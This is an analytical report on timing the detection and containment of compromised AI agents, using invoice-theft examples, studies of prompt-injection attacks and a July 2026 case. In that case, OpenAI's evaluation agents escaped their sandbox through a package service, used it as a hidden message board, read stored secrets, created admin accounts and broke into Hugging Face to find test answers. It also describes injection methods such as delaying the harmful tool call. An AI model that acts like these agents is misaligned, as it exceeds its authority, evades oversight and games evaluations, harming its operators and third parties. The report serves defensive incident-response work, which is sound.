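# Measuring how long it takes to detect and contain a compromised AI agent

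## What agent compromise is and why response time matters

An AI agent is a large language model that runs inside software able to act on its output. The model reads its inputs, plans a series of steps, calls tools such as a mail program, a database or a command line, and uses the results to choose the next step. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines agents similarly and stresses the real-world privileges behind the tools. To use a tool, an agent usually has to present a credential, such as a password, a key or an access token. The system that receives the credential checks it but has no way to check why the model made the call.

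An agent is compromised when it acts, or its credentials are used, outside the authority its operator gave it. The damage depends on what the agent can access and how long the compromise lasts.

### Four routes to the same state

1. An attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes tests of this kind. In one of them the planted text tells the agent to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient.
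2. An attacker steals the agent's credentials and never touches the model. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes thieves who take keys and access tokens from a software vendor and use them to enter the systems of its customers. A token that an agent holds is worth just as much to them.
3. Someone tampers with a component the agent relies on, for instance a plug-in or its stored memory. Hossain and colleagues describe poisoned memory that corrupts an agent's reasoning little by little.
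4. The agent exceeds its authority in pursuit of a goal, with no attacker involved. An agent with orders to make a failing test pass might find an administrator's key in a log file and use it to switch the test off. OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

The routes to compromise differ in who is to blame and what repair they need, but the same time measurements apply to all of them. Each has a first action that the operator did not authorise, a first alert that correctly points to it, and a last moment when the agent can still act or its credentials still work. Responders also often learn the cause last. An agent that is emailing out customer files looks much the same whether it is following instructions from a web page or someone has stolen its token, and in both cases the urgent job is to end its access.

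### Two intervals and their many names

Suppose an agent takes its first unauthorised action at 02:00. At 02:40 a correct alert reaches the engineer on call. A colleague starts to repair the damaged service at 03:00, and at 03:10 the engineer revokes the last credential and stops the last copy of the agent. The service works again at 05:00. By 11:00 the team has made a change that prevents a repeat.

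The detection delay is the time from the first unauthorised action to detection, which is the first alert that correctly points to the compromise and reaches a person or program able to act on it. Here the delay is 40 minutes. The containment latency is the time from detection to effective containment, the moment after which the agent, its copies and its credentials can take no further unauthorised action. Here it is 30 minutes. The exposure time is the sum of the two, 70 minutes.

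Security teams have older names for these intervals but don't always use them consistently. Hurley's *Dwell time dips down, but hasty hackers still have the upper hand* (2022) reports Mandiant's definition of "dwell time", which runs from compromise to detection and so matches the detection delay. *Dwell time declining* (2024), an article by the security vendor Barracuda, uses the term for the whole time the intruder has access, whether the defender evicts the intruder or the intruder leaves after getting what they came for. That definition is closer to the exposure time.

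MTTD, mean time to detect, is fairly stable: it averages the gap between the start of an attack and its discovery. MTTR is the troublesome one. Atlassian's *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF*, a guide from a maker of incident-management software, gives four readings of the "R": repair, recovery, resolve and respond. Cyberhaven's *MTTD and MTTR* (2026) also reads it as "respond" but stops the clock at containment, where Atlassian waits until the service is fully functional. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* adds mean time to contain, which sounds like containment latency but includes the time to detect. Applied to the incident above, with the first unauthorised action as the start of the failure, the definitions give these values:

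| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to repair (Atlassian) | Repair begins, 03:00 | Service works, 05:00 | 2 h |
| Time to recovery (Atlassian) | Failure, 02:00 | Service works, 05:00 | 3 h |
| Time to resolve (Atlassian) | Failure, 02:00 | Repeat prevented, 11:00 | 9 h |
| Time to respond (Atlassian) | First alert, 02:40 | Service works, 05:00 | 2 h 20 min |
| Time to respond (Cyberhaven) | Detection, 02:40 | Containment, 03:10 | 30 min |
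| Time to contain (TechTarget) | Attack begins, 02:00 | Containment, 03:10 | 1 h 10 min |

So a team could truthfully report an MTTR of 30 minutes or nine hours for the same night. Atlassian warns that teams often count only business hours, in which case the team could report the nine hours as two, because the work ended two hours after the office opened at 09:00.

Written definitions do not guarantee consistent measurements either. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) studies the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of 5,856 disclosed incidents. The database's rules count containment time from the initial compromise. Yet one entry gives a year to discovery and 15 days to containment, so whoever filled it in presumably counted containment time from discovery.

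### Schwartau's inequality

The argument for watching the sum of the two intervals comes from Winn Schwartau, an American security consultant. He presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON on 1 August 1998, in a talk called *Introducing the Time Based Security model*, and the journal *Computers & Security* carried his first full paper on it, *Time-based security explained*, the same year. (Farhang and Grossklags date the idea to 1999, which is a year late.) In a short article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau (2000) put the rule in plain words: a network counts as secure only if its protection lasts longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. In symbols,

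P > D + R

where P is protection time, D detection time and R reaction time. For agents, P corresponds to the time to objective, meaning the time a compromised agent or attacker needs to cause a specified harm, while D is the detection delay and R the containment latency.

P makes sense for a bank vault because someone can test how long a cutting torch takes to get through the wall. In Schwartau's contrasting example of a jewellery shop, one hammer blow opens the window, so P is zero. The alarm trips within a second. Calling the police, their check of the call and the dispatch of a car take 20 seconds each, and the drive takes one to four minutes. With P at zero, the inequality cannot hold, and the exposure is E = D + R. Schwartau puts it at 121 seconds, which assumes the fastest drive and is therefore the right figure for a cautious robber. An owner estimating how much she could lose should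 assume the slowest drive, which gives 301 seconds.

Schwartau recommends P = 0 for computer networks as well, because nobody can say how long a firewall will hold against a previously unseen attack. In his worked example, detection takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to get into a position to act, and the fix takes two more. This gives the attacker 9 minutes and 10 seconds of free access, seven minutes of which are spent notifying the person and waiting for them to get into position. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reached a similar view in April 1999 in *A Personal Message from the Author*, which calls reducing the "window of exposure" the real purpose of security.

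Farhang and Grossklags found only five incidents with an exact figure for how long the intruder needed to take data out. Four of these also had an exact discovery time, and the inequality failed in all four. The intruder took the data after 7 days and was discovered after 10 in one case, and the other pairs of times were 2 days and 15 days, two weeks and a month, and two months and a year. Even an instant reaction could not have saved the data, because P was already smaller than D. But four cases are very few, and public breach databases probably over-represent incidents in which the thief succeeded.

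### What agents change

The obvious change is speed. An agent that makes one tool call every two seconds makes 900 calls in 30 minutes. In the incident above, the agent makes those 900 calls after the alarm, on top of the 1,200 it made before it.

Suppose the objective is to copy 100,000 customer records and each call returns 50. The agent needs 2,000 calls, which take 66 minutes and 40 seconds. The exposure time was 70 minutes, so the defence fails by a little over three minutes. If the engineer had been five minutes faster, the inequality would have held, but the agent would still have copied 97,500 records. Schwartau's rule works well for harms that happen all at once, such as the deletion of a backup. When every call does some harm, the exposure time is a better guide.

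Agents also run in parallel. Ten copies at the same pace make 9,000 calls in half an hour, and if a responder stops only nine, the tenth keeps making calls. Hossain and colleagues warn that an attack can spread between agents unnoticed, so the responder may not know how many to stop.

Agents also work at all hours. Atlassian illustrates the convention of counting only business hours towards MTTR with a team that goes home at closing time and returns 16 hours later, and none of those hours count. Excluding them does no harm if the team has already restored its service, but a compromised agent that still has access would make 28,800 calls in that time at a rate of one every two seconds.

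The hardest change to deal with is probably that the harmful actions use permitted tools. In CAISI's tests, the hijacked agents sent emails, ran downloaded programs and passed on files. An assistant may have good reason to do any of these, and each call may look normal on its own. Hossain and colleagues add that the effects of an injected instruction may not become noticeable until after many intermediate actions. D can therefore grow while P shrinks.

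Operators also can't count on keeping attackers out. CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded in 81%. Over a set of five harmful tasks, average success rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The model is old and these rates will not carry over to current ones, but attackers can still adapt and retry, which supports Schwartau's habit of setting P to zero.

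Ordinary cybercrime has also sped up. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing its access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He attributes this to the first group often installing the second group's tools during the break-in, rather than to AI, and he attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures. Even so, a defence that begins by paging someone is too slow to respond within 22 seconds.

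The operator also has some advantages. A program can revoke an agent's token without waiting for a person to respond, which shortens R, and a cap on records per hour lengthens P.

### Mean, median, percentile and tail

One incident has one exposure time. A team that handles many has a list, and has to summarise it. Take ten response times in minutes, measured from detection to containment:

4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 19, 240

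The mean is the sum divided by the number of cases, or 320 / 10 = 32 minutes. This isn't typical of any of the cases, since nine were faster and the tenth was far slower. The median is the middle of the sorted list, which for ten values is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Here it is 8.5 minutes, and it would be the same whether the slowest case took 20 minutes or 20 days.

A percentile is the value below which a given share of cases falls, so the median is the 50th percentile. A simple rule for the 90th percentile takes the ninth of the ten values, 19 minutes. Spreadsheets commonly interpolate between neighbouring values and return 41.1 minutes for the same list, which is a reason to state the rule along with the number. Only one case in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile, so ten cases are too few to locate it, and the simple rule returns the maximum, 240 minutes. The tail is the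 small share of cases with the longest times. Here it is a single case, which accounts for three quarters of all the minutes in which an agent could do damage.

Real data have the same lopsided shape. For the 150 incidents with an exact discovery time, Farhang and Grossklags calculated a mean of 198 days, but about 72% of the incidents were discovered in less time than that. The longest took six years, and without it the mean would drop to about 185 days.

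To calculate a mean, they had to discard another 175 entries, many of which gave only a unit, such as "Hours", with no number. *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, from the US standards institute NIST (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), lists medians and percentiles among the statistics for data that can only be ranked, while a mean requires equal intervals between values. They could have kept many of the discarded entries by calculating a median to the nearest unit.

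The median dwell time does not show how long the slower half of intrusions lasted. Kutscher gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stayed hidden for longer, often in network devices that produce little monitoring data. The median for espionage cases alone was 122 days, and intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400. By then, a company that keeps its logs for 90 days has no record of how they got in.

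## Choosing the moments that start and stop each clock

A duration is the difference between two timestamps, and a compromise has at least ten to choose from. Suppose a company runs two copies of an agent that files supplier invoices. One evening a supplier's PDF arrives with hidden instructions telling the agent to finish the night's bookkeeping and then email every invoice on file to an outside address.

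| | Event | Time | Minutes since previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | Hostile content becomes readable to the agent | 22:00 | – |
| t2 | Agent takes its first unauthorised action | 23:10 | 70 |
| t3 | First trace appears in a log | 23:12 | 2 |
| t4 | Detector raises an alert | 01:30 | 138 |
| t5 | Alert reaches someone able to act | 05:50 | 260 |
| t6 | That person acknowledges it | 05:58 | 8 |
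| t7 | Responder decides to contain | 06:00 | 2 |
| t8 | Responder issues the containment command | 06:02 | 2 |
| t9 | Agent takes its last unauthorised action | 06:40 | 38 |
| t10 | Checks confirm containment | 07:00 | 20 |

The alert takes so long to arrive because it goes to a shared mailbox that nobody reads at night. At 05:50 a scheduled job forwards it to the on-call engineer's phone. Her command disables the agent's account, which stops one copy immediately, but the other copy has an access token that stays valid until 06:40.

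The main intervals are:

- detection delay = t5 − t2 = 6 h 40 min
- containment latency = t9 − t5 = 50 min
- exposure time = t9 − t2 = 7 h 30 min

Stopping the containment clock at t9 works here because the token expires in the same minute as the last email. An idle agent can keep its access long after its last action, so in general effective containment falls between t9 and t10. If no log shows when the last credential stopped working, the record should give a range, which here would be 50 to 70 minutes.

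The smaller gaps are also worth keeping because they have different fixes. A better detector could shorten the 138 minutes between the first trace and the alert, but not the 260 minutes the alert spent in the mailbox. Some events don't occur in every incident. If a program revokes the token automatically, nobody acknowledges the alert, so t6 should read "did not happen" rather than "unknown".

### From four minutes to nine hours

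| Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert acknowledged, t6 | Containment command, t8 | 4 min |
| Alert delivered, t5 | Containment command, t8 | 12 min |
| Alert delivered, t5 | Last unauthorised action, t9 | 50 min |
| Alert raised, t4 | Last unauthorised action, t9 | 5 h 10 min |
| First unauthorised action, t2 | Last unauthorised action, t9 | 7 h 30 min |
| Hostile content readable, t1 | Containment verified, t10 | 9 h |

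As with MTTR, every row correctly measures the same night. The disputed end points are when the compromise started, when it was detected and when it was contained.

### Exposure or first deviation

People who test agents often start the clock at t1, because they planted the hostile text themselves and know exactly when the agent read it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this point the exposure state and defines it as the earliest moment when any monitor could see the injected instruction. An operator needs this timestamp to know how much warning was available.

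Starting the clock at exposure is a problem because many exposures do not lead to a compromise. Jia and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated office and banking tasks. Their main agent, the small open model Qwen3-8B, followed the instructions in 48% of the banking cases and 68% of the workplace-chat cases when it did not write out its reasoning first. A clock started at exposure would also have run in the other cases, where there was no compromise to time.

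Exposure does not always settle the outcome. In one study, researchers replayed each episode up to the point where the agent had read the text containing the instruction, then let it continue several times from there. Without written reasoning, differences between starting points accounted for 91% of the variation in outcomes, so the result was largely fixed at exposure. With written reasoning, that share fell to 62%, and the agent often followed the instruction in one continuation and ignored it in another.

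Another, simpler objection to t1 is that it doesn't exist for compromises that involve no hostile content, such as those caused by stolen credentials or an agent's own pursuit of a goal. Every compromise has a t2, and the damage starts then, so the detection delay also starts at t2.

How much the choice matters depends on the attack. According to *AgentSentry* (2026), the injected instructions in most AgentDojo runs can influence the agent's next step after it reads them. Jia and colleagues found that the agent acted in the same step in which it read the injection in 29% of the compliant banking episodes and 66% of the compliant chat episodes. In such cases t1 and t2 nearly coincide, but an attacker can widen the gap between them.

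### CODEL's attack latency

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, measure that gap. CODEL is a method for training agents to resist injected instructions, and it searches for attacks that take effect late. Its attack latency is

Λ = t_dev − t_inj

where t_inj is the turn at which the hostile text enters a tool's output and t_dev is the turn at which the agent first departs from its task to serve the attacker. A turn is one round of the agent acting and reading the result. Yang and colleagues describe Λ as how long a defender stays unaware, which could mislead someone looking for a detection delay. No alarm enters the formula, and the "defender" is the agent itself. In the notation above, Λ corresponds to t2 − t1, counted in turns, and it ends where the detection delay begins.

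One of their attacks hides in a landlord's letter about a rent increase. The letter contains a legitimate request to change a standing order. It also contains a false "correction" with instructions to make that change first and then send €50 to the attacker's account as arrears. The agent deviates two turns after reading the letter, and the step in between looks normal.

Delaying the harmful tool call helps the attacker. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that several reasonable tool calls came before the harmful one, keeping the goal and target tool the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a program that screens an agent's actions, and from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions.

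The testers choose the injection turn, so they know it exactly. A second language model acts as judge to find the deviation turn. It receives the attacked run and a clean run of the same task, without the injection, and looks for the first action that only the injected instruction can explain. An action that also appears in the clean run does not count. If the judge decides that the attack failed, the run yields no latency measurement.

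One source of error in this procedure is that the judge can be wrong about whether an attack succeeded. Three human experts labelled 80 runs from each of three datasets, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs in 90% to 93.75% of cases. On the AgentDojo data, the judge missed 3 of 40 successful attacks, so their latencies are left out of the measurements. It also counted 2 of 40 failed attacks as successes, which can add latencies for deviations that never happened.

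The dating itself is less well tested. Yang and colleagues report 100% "turn consistency", but this only means the chosen turn passed a feasibility check. They do not report how often a human would have picked the same turn. If the true latency is two turns, an error of one turn puts the measurement off by 50%.

The clean run is another weak point, because it is a single sample of what the agent might have done. Jia and colleagues found that when a reasoning agent ran the same task twice, it followed the injection in only one of the two runs up to 35% of the time. The agent's harmless actions presumably vary as well, so the judge could mistake an ordinary difference for the deviation.

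It is also unclear whether the latency scale starts at 0 or 1. Under the judge's instructions, the earliest possible reaction comes in a turn after the injection turn, so the smallest latency is 1, but the list of starting attacks includes intended latencies of 0. Anyone who counts turns should state which number means immediate compliance.

Investigators of a real incident usually have no clean run to compare with. They can still record the earliest and latest plausible times for t2, and the reason for each. They should also record each stretch of unauthorised activity separately, because a single index cannot represent an agent that complied for two steps and then recovered (*DriftNet*, 2026).

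### The alert raised or the alert delivered

Stopping the detection clock at t4 allows a fair comparison between two detectors, because each detector writes that timestamp itself and the figure does not depend on staffing. For the invoice incident, this choice gives a detection time of 2 h 20 min.

But nobody could have acted on that alert before 05:50. If the team stops the detection clock at t4 and starts the containment clock at t5, it will report 2 h 20 min for detection and 50 min for containment, and omit the 4 h 20 min of exposure in between. The same moment must therefore end detection and begin containment. Under the definition of detection used here, that moment is t5.

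*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) starts the containment clock even later. Under its scoring guide, an agent is rated on how quickly it acted to contain harm "after becoming aware of it". That is reasonable in a test of the responder's judgement, but a human team becomes aware at roughly t6, so starting the clock there leaves out the time before anyone answered the phone.

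An alert should count as delivered only when it reaches someone able to act on it, so a message in an unread mailbox does not qualify. A call to the engineer on duty does, and if she sleeps through it, the lost minutes count as containment latency. Late log entries can also delay the alert, which is one reason to record t3 separately.

### The command or its effect

Most systems log a command to the second, and t8 is a good measure of how fast the responders worked. *OpenSec* (2026), a test of language models as incident responders, uses a similar end point. Its "time to first containment" counts the steps until the model first executes a containment action, even one against the wrong target, so a lower number does not necessarily mean a better response. GPT-5.2 acted at step 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 at step 10.6, but Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of false positives.

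*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines containment by its result. An AI system may survive in a contained state, but it must no longer be able to operate freely. This definition is closer to what a victim cares about than one based on when the containment command is sent. In the invoice incident, latency is 12 minutes if the clock stops at the command, but 50 minutes if it stops when the command takes effect.

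A command that kills the agent may not end the harm. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent installs an hourly scheduled job and writes a script that opens a connection to the attacker. An hour later the operating system's scheduler runs the script in a process that is not a descendant of the agent's, and the agent may already have exited. A responder who killed the agent after ten minutes and stopped the clock there would have recorded containment 50 minutes before the connection opened. Responders therefore have to count actions by anything the agent left behind when they identify the last unauthorised action, and only tests can establish that nothing remains.

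Some measures include time after containment. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, present a system that lets an agent detect and repair its own incidents. Their "response time" covers both containment and recovery, and came to 10.5 seconds for an agent that runs code and 25.9 seconds for one that operates a browser. Their "check time", 6.9 and 11.7 seconds for the same agents, starts when a tool call triggers a rule, so it cannot include earlier unauthorised actions that no rule covered. They warn against comparing these figures, which describe single steps, with dwell time or mean time to contain, which describe whole breaches.

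### Abid and Nanda's metrics

Abid and Nanda (2025), in *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response*, an IEEE paper, propose a formula for containment latency together with grades for the result:

CL = T_contain − T_detection

T_detection is the time someone or something first detected the abuse of AI, and T_contain is the time the containment action was "successfully executed". A latency of 10 minutes or less is rated Good, 11 to 20 minutes Moderate, and more than 20 Poor.

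The formula is sound, but it doesn't define the disputed start and end points precisely. "First detected" could mean t4 or t5. A revocation command can also execute successfully while older tokens keep working, although Abid and Nanda's prose definition requires that access be successfully restricted or revoked. Under their bands, the invoice incident rates Good if measured from acknowledgement to command, Moderate from delivery to command, and Poor from delivery to the last unauthorised action.

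Abid and Nanda apply this and four other metrics to two invented scenarios. In the first, an attacker logs in to a financial firm's Microsoft 365 account with bought credentials and uses the Copilot assistant to write 45 phishing emails in the finance chief's name. In the second, a contractor keeps access to a law firm's Google Workspace after leaving and uses Gemini to process more than 200 sensitive documents.

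| Metric | Calculation | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to AI leverage | First malicious prompt minus initial access | 18 min, Good | 210 min, Poor |
| AI amplification ratio | Attacker's actions via AI ÷ all attacker's actions | 0.75, Good | 0.89, Good |
| Detection coverage | Logged or flagged AI activities ÷ all AI activities by the attacker | 44.4%, Poor | 50.0%, Poor |
| Containment latency | Containment minus detection | 65 min, Poor | 22 min, Moderate |
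| Forensic coverage score | Retrievable evidence items ÷ expected items | 30%, Poor | 75.3%, Moderate |

The 22 minutes in the second scenario should be rated Poor under the paper's own bands. That scenario's timeline is also hard to reconcile, because the contractor uses Gemini over six days, yet the activity stays undetected for only 18 hours and the firm then cuts off access within 22 minutes. The 18 hours would have to start at a later event that Abid and Nanda do not name.

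The other metrics have problems too. The amplification ratio divides a part by the whole, so it cannot exceed 1. Its Moderate band starts at 1.01, so every possible incident rates Good. The time to AI leverage rates Good when the attacker turns to AI within 30 minutes, on the grounds that fast attacks are noisier and easier to detect.

Abid and Nanda cite no source for the containment bands. They acknowledge that their thresholds come from expert judgement and scenario studies, and that neither scenario is a real incident. They also acknowledge that the metrics still need empirical validation. A team can use the formula once it has decided when the clock starts and stops, but it has little reason to treat 10 or 20 minutes as a standard.

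### Actions, bytes and money

A limit in minutes also doesn't account for how much an agent does in a minute. In the invoice incident, suppose the first copy sends 300 files before the containment command. The second copy is busy with a longer job and starts sending only after the command, but it sends 900 files before its token expires. The 38 minutes after the command are then 8% of the exposure time, but 75% of the stolen files are sent during them.

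Real activity is uneven as well. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions over the four and a half days of the July 2026 intrusion, most of them on a single day. Even if "most" means barely more than half, the average number of actions per hour was at least three times as high on that day as on the others.

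Counting actions or steps makes sense when each one does a similar amount of harm. It also suits laboratory tests, where the duration in minutes depends on hardware speed. The 2026 study *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines attacks that scatter fragments of a harmful payload through a run and assemble them only after the final step. At its most permissive setting, a detector flagged 99.1% of the unsafe runs, a median of six steps after the first injection. A version trained on incomplete runs raised its first alarm with a median of twelve steps left. The number of steps left is the useful figure because an automatic stop at any of them would prevent the assembly.

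Actions are a poor unit when their sizes vary, because exporting a whole database and reading a single record each count as one action. Bytes or records are better for data theft, and money is better for an agent that can make payments, since a single transfer may do all the harm. Minutes are still needed alongside these units because people respond in minutes and access tokens expire after a set time. It is sensible to choose the second unit before an incident and record its running total at t2, t5, t8 and t9.

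### Blocked actions and dismissed alerts

Sometimes a control stops an unauthorised action before it executes. Xiao and colleagues' system, for example, writes new rules after an incident, checks each later plan against them and blocks any matching step before a tool is called. The attempt should have its own entry, with the time, the intended action and the control that stopped it. It should not count as t2, because nothing unauthorised took effect. The entry has to come from the control's log, since the tool received no call to record. If the agent reads an injection and refuses it, the record has a t1 and no t2.

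When every attempt fails, the exposure time is zero and the case belongs in a separate count of prevented compromises. Including such cases in the average exposure time makes a team look faster than it is. For example, nine blocked attempts and one 50-minute exposure average 5 minutes.

A block does not end the compromise, because the hijacked agent still has its credentials and may try another tool. Suppose the block alerts an engineer, and ten minutes later the agent completes an action. Then t5 − t2 is minus ten minutes. The record should keep both timestamps and note the ten minutes of warning. The reported detection delay should be zero, and the containment clock should start at t2, so that the two intervals still add up to the exposure time. Yang and colleagues likewise replace negative values with zero when they scale attack latency from 0 to 1.

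A responder may also review a correct alert and dismiss it. OpenAI's responders did something like this on 27 June 2026, when they traced an alert about network scanning to a security evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The alert still counts as detection if it correctly pointed to the compromise. The time lost afterwards is containment latency, because the responder's wrong decision caused the delay.

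Suppose the invoice alert had reached the engineer at 01:30, she had dismissed it at 01:40, and a second alert at 05:50 had prompted the same containment steps. The detection delay would be 2 h 20 min and the containment latency 5 h 10 min. The exposure time would still be 7 h 30 min. If the team counted only the second alert, it would report a detection delay of 6 h 40 min and might look for a better detector. To prevent this mistake, the record needs to include the time of the dismissal, the reason for it, and the time of the later alert that led to action.

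## Timing a real case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion, including a table of nearly 70 events timed to the minute in UTC. Only five entries clearly concern something the defenders saw or did, so the attack is much easier to time than the response. The table is also OpenAI's account of its own conduct, although outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed how the models behaved.

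The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet, but they could fetch software from an internal package service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory. They found ways to reach the internet through it and to leave each other messages on it. Some inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

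The July events fit the list from the previous section as follows:

| | Event | Time in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Hostile content becomes readable to the agent | Did not happen |
| t2 | Agent takes its first unauthorised action | 8 July, 00:06 |
| t3 | First trace appears in a log | Not stated |
| t4 | Detector raises an alert | 19 July, 12:03 |
| t5 | Alert reaches someone able to act | Not stated |
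| t6 | That person acknowledges it | Not stated |
| t7 | Responder decides to contain | Not stated |
| t8 | Responders begin to stop the runs | 19 July, 17:37 |
| t9 | Agent takes its last unauthorised action | Not stated |
| t10 | Checks confirm containment | Not stated |

The entry for t1 is right for the agent that got out first, since no attacker planted anything for it. It's less clearly right for the agents that followed, because OpenAI found that messages from other agents drew them away from their tasks. For those agents, t1 would be when they read the messages on the board.

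The missing t5, the time when a person learned of the alert, matters more. The alert went off at 12:03, and someone must have known about it by 17:37, but the alert could have sat unread for much of the 5 h 34 min in between, or the time could have been spent on an investigation or a slow decision. The uncertainty is only about 2% of the detection delay of eleven and a half days, but it is serious for the containment latency, which could be anything from minutes to five and a half hours, measured from when a person learned of the alert to the first stop.

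### Five possible starts

| Clock starts | To the alert of 27 June | To the incident of 5 July, 19:50 | To the alert of 19 July, 12:03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file written to the package service, 20 April, 07:59 | about 68 d | 76 d 12 h | 90 d 4 h |
| First outside access through the service, 26 May, 18:24 | 31 d 6 h to 32 d 6 h | 40 d 1 h | 53 d 18 h |
| Administrator rights over the service, 26 June, 20:15 | 4 h to 28 h | 9 d | 22 d 16 h |
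| Renewed outside access, 8 July, 00:06 | – | – | 11 d 12 h |
| First file disclosed by Hugging Face's servers, 11 July, 04:38 | – | – | 8 d 7 h |

The ranges in the second column arise because OpenAI gives a date for the June alert but no time of day.

April is a weak starting point for the timing because OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the package service, and they could write files to it without exploiting a flaw. Whether that exceeded their authority depends on rules that OpenAI hasn't published. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet and failed, so that event counts as a blocked attempt.

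A stronger candidate for the start is 13 May, 67 days before the July alert. An agent couldn't find a file it needed, so it searched for it using a stranger's Hugging Face token left exposed online. That run had permission to browse the internet, but presumably not to log in as somebody else. OpenAI does not give the hour or say whether the token worked. The access on 26 May is therefore the earliest start with both a clear breach of authority and a stated time.

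The incident started on 8 July, when the agent opened a public bug-tracking page for an open-source project. This counts as the start, though it looks harmless, because the agent had no permission to reach any outside page and the same route later led to Hugging Face.

### Warnings before July

Around 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the alert of 19 July, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. If that team could have stopped the run, the detection delay was close to zero. OpenAI doesn't say who was on the team, what powers it had or whether it told anyone. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages to each other meant.

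The 27 June alert is a better candidate for the moment of detection. The alert was correct, and it reached people who could act and who understood much of what was happening. They had found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network, but they let the run continue. Two days later, the agents began running their own commands on the package service.

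The agents' heavy use then crashed the service late on 4 July. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. They took the service offline and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 the next morning.

Containment took less than five and a half hours from the opening of that incident, but between 7 d 20 h and 9 d 1 h from the June alert. The longer figure is the right one, as with the dismissed invoice alert, and it includes a week in which the agents kept administrator rights. The detector had raised the alarm within about a day of the agents gaining those rights.

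### One compromise or two

The rebuilt package service had new restrictions, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July an agent got out again, less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

Containment on 5 July was incomplete because effective containment covers an agent's copies too, and the models themselves were still in use. Someone could argue that it succeeded and that a separate compromise began on 8 July, since OpenAI had taken the old service down and the agents needed a new way out. But *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, puts the start of training for the "highly persistent" model on 11 June, when the old message board was still up. OpenAI confirms that the agents that built a new board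 on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the old one existed.

Measured up to the deletion of the last rogue account for which OpenAI gives a time, the exposure is 54 d 7 h if there was one compromise. If there were two, their exposure times are 40 d 7 h and 12 d 1 h, a total less than two days shorter. The detection delay depends far more on whether there was one compromise or two. For a single compromise that began on 26 May, the delay is about a month if the June alert counts as the detection, or almost zero if the internal team's observation does. For a separate compromise that began on 8 July, it is eleven and a half days. An investigator who can't determine whether there were one or two should report the two periods separately and give their sum, because a single detection delay would hide the failed repair between them.

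### After the alert of 19 July

| Event | Time | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read 956 stored secrets | 19 July, 14:43 | 2 h 40 min |
| Agents gain full control of the underlying machine | 15:59 | 3 h 56 min |
| Agent creates an administrator account | 16:48 | 4 h 45 min |
| Agent solves the challenge it had been set | 17:34 | 5 h 31 min |
| Responders begin to stop the runs | 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
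| Responders delete the administrator account | 20 July, 00:55 | 12 h 52 min |
| OpenAI has reports that the model family is shut down | by 23 July | at most 4 d 12 h |
| OpenAI stops training and use of the main model and its derivatives | 25 July | 5 d 12 h to 6 d 12 h |
| OpenAI finds one more version and shuts it down | 29 July | 9 d 12 h to 10 d 12 h |

The time between the alert and the first stop was about 2% of the exposure that began on 8 July, but some of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems happened then. The 956 secrets included credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. To protect them, responders would have had to cut the agents off within 2 h 40 min of the alert. The agent also solved its test three minutes before responders stopped the runs.

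OpenAI lists containers created by agents as deleted at 17:11 but doesn't say who deleted them. If the responders did, containment work began 26 minutes earlier than the table shows. The agents may equally have deleted them to clean up after themselves.

The end point is harder to determine. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, but OpenAI doesn't say when the last one stopped, so 17:37 can't be the end point. The deletion at 00:55 is a better choice, but it covers only one account, and responders removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 message-board repositories during the first hours of 20 July. The only account with a known lifetime existed for 8 h 7 min, including more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs.

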